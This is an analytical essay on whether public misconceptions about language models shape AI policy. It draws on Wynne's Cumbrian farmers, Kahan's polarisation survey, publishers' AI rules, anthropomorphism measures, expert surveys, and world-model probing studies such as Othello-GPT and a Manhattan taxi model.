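Sturgis and Allum found that scientific knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, which counts against the view that Wynne had refuted this link. But attitudes were also associated with what Bauer and colleagues call "political sophistication", and the effect of knowing more science depended on how much a person knew about politics. Neither the simple deficit model nor a model based on trust alone fits this result.

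The sheep farmers had learned about the institutions at first hand and trusted them less for it. In the national survey, however, people who knew more about politics tended to be more favourable to science. So the contextual model does not imply that learning how institutions work always lowers people's opinion of them.

However, the measure is indirect, because a farmer could know the rules of British elections without knowing what the Ministry of Agriculture had measured on the hills before 1986. When the farmers asked for those figures, the Ministry sent data from after the accident, and then data from the coast. A single survey also cannot show whether the knowledge or the attitude came first.

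Research on biotechnology is similarly mixed. *Attitudes to biotechnology* used statistical models to estimate what British people would think if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public. Knowledge seemed to shape opinion, but its effect varied with the application and with the person's place in society. Allum and colleagues cite an American study by Susanna Priest in which knowledge of genetics was associated with support for biotechnology even after she controlled for trust in institutions. They also cite work by Martin and Tait, who found that very knowledgeable people held strong views of agricultural biotechnology, both positive and negative.

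### Values and the best-informed citizens

People also differ in what they care about, and knowledge may only help them defend it. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Many Americans worried less about climate change than climate scientists thought they should, and the study compared two explanations. One was that people know too little science and reason poorly with numbers. The other was that people form beliefs about risk that suit the values of their groups.

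Kahan and colleagues measured science literacy with quiz items on physics and biology, and numeracy with fourteen word problems. In one, respondents had to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first, so the problem tests whether people stop to calculate. The researchers also used other questions to place respondents on two scales of values, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community.

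Concern about climate change fell very slightly as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance were the cause of low concern, higher scores should have come with more concern. Values made a much larger difference. People in the more egalitarian and communitarian halves of the two scales rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, compared with 3.15 for people in the more hierarchical and individualistic halves.

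The groups were further apart among members who knew more and reasoned better. Among the egalitarian communitarians, higher scores went with slightly more concern (a correlation of 0.08), and among the hierarchical individualists with slightly less (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose. If people followed their group only because they could not follow the evidence, as a defender of the deficit model might argue, these gaps should have narrowed. The interaction term in the equation describes the same pattern, with values in place of institutional knowledge.

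Kahan and colleagues think each person is behaving sensibly. One citizen's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect their friendships. Colleagues may avoid an Oklahoma City oil refinery worker who worries about global warming, or a Boston professor who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. People who are good with evidence are also good at finding evidence for their own side and explaining away the rest. The harm is collective, because a society divided this way is slow to accept facts that everyone needs.

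Kahan and colleagues call this interpretation provisional and want experiments to test it. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation within a group, so literacy made little difference in either direction. The quiz also asked about electrons and antibiotics rather than the climate, and lessons on climate science might have a different effect. The gap of more than four points between people with different values is large and well supported. The researchers still recommend providing information, but through people from varied backgrounds who present policies in ways that do not make accepting the science feel like a betrayal of one's group.

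The explanation applies only where a belief has become a sign of which group a person belongs to, as belief about climate change had in the United States by 2012. Probably no one would lose friends over whether chatbots look up their answers in a database. But whether the government should restrain AI companies could divide people by their values, and teaching them about tokens might then only give each side better arguments.

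### Wrong about tokens and right about the company

Wynne turned the farmers' reasoning into a list of criteria that lay people use to judge experts. Most of the criteria apply to AI with little change.

| Criterion | What the farmers saw | A question to ask about an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the knowledge work? | The three-week forecast failed | Did its last product do what it promised? |
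| Do the experts use other people's knowledge? | They fenced in hill sheep | Did it consult the people who will work with the product? |
| Are they open to criticism? | Nobody admitted the mistake | Does it publish its failures? |
| Whom do they work for? | Scientists spoke for a ministry that the farmers distrusted | Who pays for the safety tests? |

People can ask these questions and understand the answers without knowing what a token is. Imagine a hospital that plans to buy a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, and a nurse who opposes it. She believes, wrongly, that the chatbot copies its sentences from a database. She also knows that the supplier ran the only tests, that its previous product kept failing on night shifts, and that the regulator has two inspectors for the whole region. A lesson on how language models work would correct her false belief but wouldn't answer her objection.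 It might even strengthen the objection, because she would learn that the summaries can contain invented details. The hospital's software engineer may understand the attention mechanism perfectly but wrongly assume that someone independent has tested the product. The engineer would score higher on a quiz about language models, but the nurse has better grounds for an opinion on the purchase.

The nurse could also have been wrong about the supplier. The Cumbrian farmers accused the scientists both of having known all along that the contamination would last and of being too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Wynne concedes that the accusations contradict each other if taken literally, but reads both as protests against the same treatment. That may explain the accusations, but it does not make both of them true. False beliefs about institutions can also produce too much trust. Someone who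 wrongly thinks that a government agency approves every chatbot before release has less reason to check a chatbot's answers.

A defender of the deficit model might therefore suggest teaching people about institutions too. That would help the person who believes in the imaginary agency, but it would have done little for the farmers, who had learned about the nuclear authorities by living next to them for thirty years. To win back their trust, the Ministry would have had to admit its mistakes and listen to what the farmers knew about sheep.

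### When a decision turns on a technical fact

Trust would not have removed the caesium from the grass. How long the ban needed to last depended on the chemistry of peat, and the experts got it wrong because they lacked technical knowledge. AI policy also depends on technical facts. A legislator who thinks that a model's abilities all come from pretraining might write a law that covers only companies with very large pretraining runs. The law could then miss systems that owe much of their ability to later training, even if the public trusted the legislator.

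Contextualists can accept all of this and still argue that the facts settle only part of the decision. Scientists can measure how much caesium a lamb contains, but people still have to decide how much to tolerate in their food and whether farmers or taxpayers should bear the loss. Engineers can likewise estimate how many systems a legal threshold would cover, but not how much risk the public should accept from the rest.

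Legislators cannot check most technical claims, so they too have to decide which advisers to trust. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known how caesium behaves in the hills and had warned the government at the time, but that the physical scientists who dominated its advisory system ignored them. Wynne calls this part of the history extremely complex. If the ecologists were right, the government went wrong more by listening to the wrong experts than by lacking knowledge. Wynne proposes that people outside a scientific speciality who have to live with its results should have a recognised right to criticise it. Heeding the farmers' objection to the fences, for example, would have saved an experiment.

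This argument is a good answer to someone who wants to teach the whole public about tokens and leave the institutions as they are. It is weaker as an excuse for legislators, who have to understand a technical fact well enough to put it into a law even after finding the right adviser. Explaining why people distrust experts also doesn't show that their distrust is justified. The hierarchical individualists in Kahan's survey agreed with people like themselves, but most climate scientists would say they greatly underestimated the danger. The farmers had better grounds, because they could point to a failed forecast, a botched trial and a history of secrecy. Lawmakers should give similar weight to distrust of an AI company or its regulator when the people who feel it can point to something the company or regulator has done.

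## The view that the errors that count are made by institutions

Only a few people, the scientists advising the government, held the false belief about soil that did the most harm in Cumbria. On the institutional view, AI policy works similarly. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators and 535 members of Congress, who depend on officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists for much of what they know about language models. An error within this group can become a rule even if no voter shares it, and a false belief held by millions of people can have no effect on legislation.

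### Folk theories among experts

Lin develops the institutional view in some detail for language models. He calls the mistaken beliefs folk theories, meaning informal accounts of how something works that guide what people do. "Folk" describes how a person explains something, whatever their education. A researcher who could write down the loss that pretraining minimises may still call a chatbot "just autocomplete", mistaking one true feature of the system for the whole, and decide on that basis not to test it.

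Several of the slogans began in careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Their claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of a broad critique that also covered the size of models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web" was an analogy with image compression. In Lin's account, such phrases turn into folk theories when people repeat them without the arguments that qualified them.

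Lin traces the resulting mistakes to four distinctions that people overlook. They confuse a model's training task with the finished product, and the probabilities a model has learned with the particular replies they see. They also mix up the places where a product can store information, and take skill at a task as proof of an agent with beliefs and aims. He sorts the mistakes into six misconceptions, each with some truth in it.

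| Misconception | What it gets right | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models only predict the next word | Pretraining uses exactly this task | Later training and tools change what the product can do |
| Models produce the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are common | Settings and instructions affect how typical the output is |
| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes copy passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
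| Chatbots remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, and some products keep records | Each product stores different things in different places |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well differs from having beliefs and aims |

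People who believe that language models can only produce average prose mistake a company's choice of settings for a property of the model. Companies often choose low temperatures, which make replies more predictable, and write cautious instructions, so users see bland prose and conclude that the mathematics makes it inevitable. The belief does have some support, since Lin cites a study in which stories written with a model's help seemed more creative individually but resembled each other more.

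His example for the belief about filters is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But training also put part of the censorship into the weights, and that part remains when the filters are gone. Outside groups have reduced it by training the model further or editing the weights. A regulator who thought of censorship as a filter might order the company to switch the filter off and believe that this had ended the censorship.

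The difference between a model and a product matters in hospitals too. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with their usual resources. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the AI assess each one separately before the AI combined the two assessments. Doctors then reached 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% with the usual resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the new routine rather than the model. If he is right, an official who approves "GPT-4 for diagnosis" still has to make the most important decision, which is how doctors will use it.

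Some institutions have drawn these distinctions well. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. Some American judges did worse after lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed citations that a chatbot had invented. They ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI. Lin objects that such orders cover AI use in general, when the danger was unchecked citations.

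### Two sentences in a publisher's rules

Publishers of scientific journals have had to turn their beliefs about language models into rules for authors. Lin applies his taxonomy to these rules and finds five of the six misconceptions in the policies of three publishers and associations in psychology. The sixth concerns fine-tuning, which does not come up in any of the policies. His criticism is fair for some sentences in the policies but not for others.

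The editorial policies of the Association for Psychological Science (APS, 2023) warn that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this warning treats language and science as opposites, and encourages readers to see models as mere text generators while ignoring search tools and checking. That seems unfair. APS wrote "can", and the warning appears in a paragraph on accuracy, alongside warnings about wrong facts and invented citations. Chatbots with search tools also make such mistakes, though less often. APS also requires authors to verify everything a model produces. Lin would rather ask how they checked the content against primary sources, but authors would need to do nearly the same thing to answer.

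Lin also criticizes the statement by APS that all language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He objects that APS has put a strong claim about the mind into its house rules and has treated creative and critical thinking as all or nothing. He is mostly right. The sentence can mean that models do not think the way humans do, which is close to what Lin believes. But it can also mean that no model produces work as original or as critical as a person's, and he has counterexamples to that. AlphaEvolve, a search system built around a language model, was tested on 67 problems in mathematics and improved on the best known solutions to several. APS offers no evidence for either reading. The sentence comes from a policy dated December 2023 and was still there when Lin checked in April 2026.

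Yet a false or doubtful sentence in a policy does harm only if a rule depends on it, and APS could delete this one without changing any of its rules. Authors would still have to disclose their use of a model and check its output, and reviewers would still have to keep manuscripts out of chatbots to protect confidentiality.

*Assistive and Generative AI Guidelines for Authors*, from Sage, which publishes the APS journals, forbids sharing sensitive information on platforms like ChatGPT and adds that anything shared with such tools "is collected for business purposes". This is untrue of a model that a psychologist downloads and runs on her own computer, because no company receives the text. If she reads the ban broadly, she will not use even that model on her confidential interviews, though it would be as private as her word processor. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* describes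 a general pattern in which publishers use claims that are true of some products to justify blanket bans.

Rules based on misconceptions also have little effect if people don't follow them. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals, 70% of which had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure of AI use. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Of 75,000 papers published since 2023 that they examined more closely, only 76 disclosed any use of AI. We cannot tell how many of the others used AI, but the number is very unlikely to be small. If almost nobody follows a policy, correcting its assumptions about language models will not change much either, though this may not hold for a statute enforced with fines.

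Institutions also don't hold beliefs the way one person does. A published policy doesn't show disagreements like the one in APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, where one journal editor wants authors to disclose every use of AI, even proofreading, and another contributor says most journal policies are not scientifically defensible.

### How researchers and headline writers describe machines

Researchers can look for folk theories in far more text than anyone could read by measuring anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human mental states to things that are not human. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) does this with a program that hides the name of a technical system in a sentence and has a language model estimate how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of human pronouns ("he", "she") to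 that of non-human ones ("it"), so it is zero when both are equally likely. If the human pronouns have a probability of 2% and the non-human ones 40%, the ratio is 0.05 and the score is about −3.

The team ran it on about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023, and on about 55,000 in computational linguistics. Scores rose over time in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than the rest. The 13,719 news headlines and opening lines that cited the papers scored higher than the abstracts, including those of the papers they cited. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) later counted abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. Among papers on large language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

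The figures are easy to over-read. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, which makes the non-human pronouns about 27 times as likely as the human ones, so most of this writing treats machines as machines. Verbs that mark a high score include "suffer" and "deceive", but also "learn", the technical term in machine learning, and part of the rise comes from the growth of that field. The program also measures only wording. A researcher who writes that a model "struggles" with long documents may believe only that it makes more mistakes on them.

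Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind the words. For example, researchers often test models with exams written for people. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't cover, because human skills tend to come together. A model's skills may not, and it may fail in ways that no examiner thought to test. An official who interprets a model's score as she would a graduate's has made an anthropomorphic mistake, even if she never describes the model in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that thinking of models as similar to people has also been useful. Having models write out their reasoning step by step came from imitating people, and it improved results.

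*AI as We Describe It* used the same kind of score on two years of English-language material about language models in health, including the full text of 2,254 news articles. Most references to the models, in news as elsewhere, scored below zero. This is compatible with the findings on headlines, since a headline can be more anthropomorphic than an abstract and still fall well short of treating the machine as a person. The articles' main shortcoming was that they rarely explained why chatbots make things up. Almost 79% mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts, but fewer than 3% explained that the models generate text instead of retrieving it.

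Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms misleads American adults. They edited real articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. Readers of one were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and readers of the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 participants each read one version, and answered questions before and after about blame for harms, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

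Hou and colleagues compared the changes using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no difference between the versions" on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the last. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and their view of AI's effect on society became more negative. These data were about 147,000 times more probable if reading had changed opinions than if it had not. The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, but that result is less reliable because the questions about testing differed before and after.

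The researchers acknowledge that a single session cannot show the effect of years of headlines. But the result suggests that critics of the press should worry less about the verbs journalists use and more about which claims they choose to print.

### Four routes from a false belief to a law

A false belief can get into policy in at least four ways, and they differ in who has to be wrong.

| Route | Who has to hold the false belief | What would count as evidence |
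|---|---|---|
| Voters demand something | A large part of the public | Opinion shifts before the law does, and the belief explains the shift |
| Lawmakers share the belief | The people who draft and vote | The belief appears in hearings or drafts, and a clause depends on it |
| Lobbyists exploit it | Lawmakers, but not necessarily the lobbyists | A submission contains the false claim and a law follows it |
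| The press sets the agenda | Possibly nobody | Coverage of one danger rises, and legislators turn to it and away from others |

The deficit model mostly concerns the voters' route, while the institutional view concerns the other three, where educating the general public would come too late or reach the wrong people.

Lawmakers can misunderstand a technology despite good intentions. When Senator Chuck Schumer called in 2023 for AI companies to explain their systems' answers, for instance, it was unclear what he thought engineers could deliver. Lobbyists can take advantage of lawmakers who cannot check their claims. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told legislators that recent advances had solved the problem of opaque models, and few of them knew enough to object. A company can profit by convincing customers that its product is more capable than it is, or by convincing regulators that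 it is easier to control.

The press can steer policy without printing anything false. *AI as We Describe It* relies on agenda-setting theory, which holds that the news influences what people think about more than what they think. If reporters write mainly about wrong answers, or about one alarming safety test, legislators will tend to hold hearings on those and neglect problems that make duller stories.

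Some confusion shows in how lawmakers and journalists classify AI. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. That is nearly twice as many bills as the year before. The media call them all "AI legislation", though they deal with anything from faked images to biased hiring software and cover search engines, chatbots, pricing algorithms and robots. Curl and Rozenshtein fear that lawmakers who do not first decide which harm they want to prevent will regulate the wrong thing.

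Many of these laws, however, do not depend on any theory of how models work. Nearly every state now bans faked sexual images of people who did not consent to them. A legislator can vote for such a ban while believing that the software thinks, copies or looks things up, because the ban concerns what people do with the output. And some of the mistakes have nothing to do with technology. Federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive election fakes because the laws were broad enough to threaten parody and satire. A better understanding of the First Amendment might have helped their drafters.

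### How far public opinion moves policy

Voters' misconceptions matter little to policy if voters have little influence on it. A well-known study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page suggests that their influence is small. As The Journalist's Resource explains, they compared what the American government did on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002 with what voters and interest groups had wanted. They used the views of people with high incomes to represent those of economic elites.

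Average citizens often got the policies they wanted, but mainly, it seemed, when richer people or organised interests wanted them too. After Gilens and Page accounted for those groups, the estimated effect of average opinion was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. This means that moving average citizens from least to most favourable raised the chance that a policy was adopted by about three percentage points, which is too small to tell apart from zero.

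Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that Gilens and Page's model cannot support so strong a claim about causes, because rich and average Americans mostly want the same things. If the two groups agree on 90 of 100 proposals, then whatever the government does about those 90 pleases both or neither, and only the other ten can show whose opinion counted. If pollsters misjudged average opinion on three of those ten, average citizens could seem powerless when they are not. Bashir ran a simulation to check whether a model of this kind could produce extreme but false results, and concluded that Gilens and Page had not established their findings. Gilens and Page have since defended them.

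The safest reading is that average opinion has less independent influence than civics textbooks suggest, and that nobody has measured how much less. Politicians can also ignore the public more easily on an obscure tax clause than on a subject that fills the news, and AI has moved from obscurity towards prominence since ChatGPT appeared.

The clearest recent test in Congress came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium, so the vote is evidence that the industry doesn't always get its way. Public worry about AI may not explain the result, though, because state officials of both parties had also fought the measure, which would have limited their own power to regulate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the move to strip it, represents Tennessee, where the music industry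 is influential and the ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. The 99 to 1 total also overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

Even if voters did decide the matter, nothing suggests that a misconception influenced them. People who understand language models perfectly well can still oppose such a moratorium because they want their own state to protect children or singers. The growth in state bills is equally ambiguous. Legislators may have introduced them because constituents were worried, because the press was full of AI, or because a bill on a fashionable subject gets attention. To show that a false belief among the public had shaped a law, a researcher would have to find a law that voters would not have wanted without that belief.

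### Do institutions only repeat what everyone believes?

A critic may argue that legislators, reporters and engineers take their folk theories from the same culture as everyone else, so separating institutional errors from public ones is artificial, and teaching the public would in time correct the institutions as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the premise of a shared culture. It describes experts who slip into talk of what a system wants or understands, and a habit of thought that decades of science fiction have reinforced. Ibrahim and Cheng likewise call anthropomorphism an automatic response that technical training does not remove.

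That last point counts against the critic's remedy, though. If years of technical work do not break researchers of the habit, a school lesson will not break future senators of it. Procedures protect institutions from their members' intuitions, for example by requiring an outside test before a purchase or having a reviewer ask what evidence supports a sentence. Individual citizens have no comparable protection, but a legislature can adopt such a procedure in a month.

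Language also spreads from researchers to the public. Researchers used "hallucination" and "learning" as technical terms before the public adopted them, and they coined "stochastic parrot." It is hard to establish which group leads. If journalists took their wording from scientists, headlines should have become more anthropomorphic as abstracts did, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant rise in headlines over the period. They had far fewer headlines than abstracts, so they could have missed a small increase.

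A common origin would not make the errors equally important. The government scientists and the shoppers who bought the lamb may both have trusted radiation experts to know their field, but only the scientists could act on that trust by telling farmers to wait three weeks. The critic is right, however, that trying to correct the beliefs of a few thousand legislators and officials by informing them still relies on the deficit model. Legislators and officials have values, loyalties and donors too, and Kahan's survey gives no reason to expect that the cleverest among them will be the easiest to persuade.

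## What experts agree and disagree on about model understanding

Correcting a legislator's beliefs about language models requires knowing which ones are wrong, and the usual standard is what researchers in the field agree on. Researchers agree on a good deal about how developers build and train models, but on much less about what models understand. The results of surveys that seem to give an expert verdict depend heavily on who was asked and how.

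### Two surveys of researchers

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who publish on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language technology. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense" (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. These 327 had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they made up about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

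The survey closed about five months before ChatGPT appeared, so the result is dated. The statement was also about what some model could do, so a researcher could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything.

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. More than four in five counted generalisation, adaptability and reasoning among their criteria for intelligence. For each of these criteria, between 54% and 59% thought that current systems lacked it. Respondents also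 marked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, and the share who chose chatbots fell between the shares for ants and amoebas.

Views differed widely among the groups behind the 29% figure. About 77% of senior researchers rejected the claim that current systems are intelligent, while about 56% of students accepted it. The 16% of respondents whose own goal is to create intelligent technology were also more likely to think it already exists. Senior researchers may know more, or students may use the systems more, but the survey can't show whether either explains the gap. Its respondents were also mostly Western academics who chose to answer a questionnaire about intelligence.

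Of the respondents, 36% said that current systems lack understanding. Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split of 2022, but the comparison is weak. Respondents ticked the qualities they thought were missing, and leaving a box empty is not the same as saying that the quality is present. For example, some 47% did not tick "embodiment", defined as being situated in a physical environment, as something that systems like ChatGPT lack. We therefore cannot assume that the 64% who did not tick "understanding" believe that these systems understand.

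Both surveys also predate the major mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026. The belief most likely to be out of date is that current systems lack reasoning, which 59% held at the start of 2025. Loakman and Lin published a newer survey of practitioners in November 2026 that covered machine consciousness and art, among other topics.

Someone who calls chatbots intelligent disagrees with most of the researchers in one sample from early 2025, but this is much weaker evidence of a misconception than believing that chatbots look up their answers in a database.

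### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that language models cannot understand comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and what somebody intends to communicate with it. To understand language, in their account, is to work out the intent from the form. A language model's training text contains only form, and Bender and Koller argue that nobody could learn how form relates to intent from form alone, however much of it they had.

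"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help her because it has no idea what a stick is.

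Bender and Koller typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot would give A usable advice, so the story has proved a poor forecast of what systems trained on text would be unable to do. Its defenders can reply that the advice helps A only because she knows what sticks and bears are, and that a system trained on a million accounts of bears still has no intentions towards her.

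That reply makes the argument depend on the definition. If understanding means recovering a speaker's intent, and text alone never reveals intent, the conclusion follows almost immediately. People who define understanding by ability will reject that definition and keep their view.

The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. In their second thought experiment, a model trains on all the Java code on the website GitHub but sees no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, so it never learns what the programs do. Developers now reward models for writing programs that pass tests, which gives the models some of the information the thought experiment excluded. A strict reader could accept the argument for a base model and leave the question open for the assistant built from it.

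Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They argued that readers supply the coherence themselves, because people interpret language by guessing what its author believes and wants, even when the text has no such author.

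Bender and Koller support their theory with results from a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a 2018 Google model, did surprisingly well. BERT had been using clues in the wording, and its score fell to chance when researchers added altered items that negated part of each argument so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. But a claim about BERT may be false of later models, and experiments can test the claim that language models contain no model of the world.

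### How researchers found a game board inside a model

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves. Each list named squares, such as "C5, D6", without showing the board, the disc colours or the rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 tournament games between people.

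After training on the random games, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before any training. To test whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised them.

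As the model processes a game, it computes a list of 512 numbers at each of its eight layers. Li and colleagues then trained a separate small program, called a probe, to predict from one of these lists whether a given square was empty, black or white. On positions it had not been trained on, the best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained copy of the model, so the information had come from the model's training and not from the probe itself.

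A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the last step tested whether the model used its internal board. The researchers chose one disc, for example a white one on E6, and adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe read the disc as black. They left the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted the moves that would be legal with a black disc there, as expected if it used the board. Across 1,000 such edits, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average error of 0.06 moves.

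At first, only a fairly complicated probe could read the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that a much simpler probe could read it too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the result depends on how researchers describe the board to the probe. Describing the discs according to whose turn it is gives a different result from calling them black and white, as researchers had been doing.

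The experiment refutes the claim that predicting the next token can never produce more than a list of surface correlations, but it does not show that Othello-GPT knows it is playing a game. Models trained on ordinary text provide some similar evidence. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work showing that Meta's Llama-2 encodes where places are and when events happened in a form that simple probes can read. Reading such information from a model is easier than showing that the model relies on it, which Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT by editing the information.

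### The taxi model that got lost

Legal moves are a weak test of whether a model tracks the state of the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each holding a thousand discs, play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the position, would still make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to explain why they wanted a harder test.

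The researchers turned taxi routes between points in Manhattan into sequences such as "north, north-east, east", each starting with the origin and destination, and trained models to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random wandering. All three did very well on the usual measures. The turn they rated most likely was almost always legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

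The harder test checks whether a model accepts the same onward routes for two taxis that have reached the same corner by different journeys and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should, because the same routes are open to both taxis. The model trained on random wandering scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the highest-scoring model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

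The gap had practical effects. The researchers sometimes forced a model to take the legal turn it ranked lowest, as a road closure might. When they did this at 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's rate of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%. For a city buying this model, that drop would matter more than the 97%.

Language models in public use had the same problem. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a definite answer, but scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treated equivalent situations alike. Even when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, GPT-4 could accept different further statements after each.

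Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi model trained on random wandering and reached a different conclusion. They found separate internal signals for nearly all of Manhattan's intersections, and could identify the taxi's position from them with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They also edited the signals, as in the Othello experiment. When they replaced the signal for the taxi's actual intersection with the signal for another intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. They also found a signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass.

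The model's routes implied a map full of nonsense because it sometimes lost track of its position, like a driver who has a good map but doesn't know where she is on it. The model has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a much smaller space, so their signals overlap, which is called superposition. Usually the true position has the strongest signal. On long trips of a kind rare in training, that signal weakens, and the overlap can make another corner look like the current one. The model then picks a turn that is legal at that corner but not at its actual position. When the researchers artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

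This improves the verdict for only one of the three models. The earlier verdict largely holds for the other two, which were trained on shortest routes, because no more than about 17% of their intersections passed the same 90% test. The model that was best at finding the shortest way across Manhattan had one of the worst maps.

### Planets without gravity

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits discovers the law behind them. Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. The researchers trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star, and it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly.

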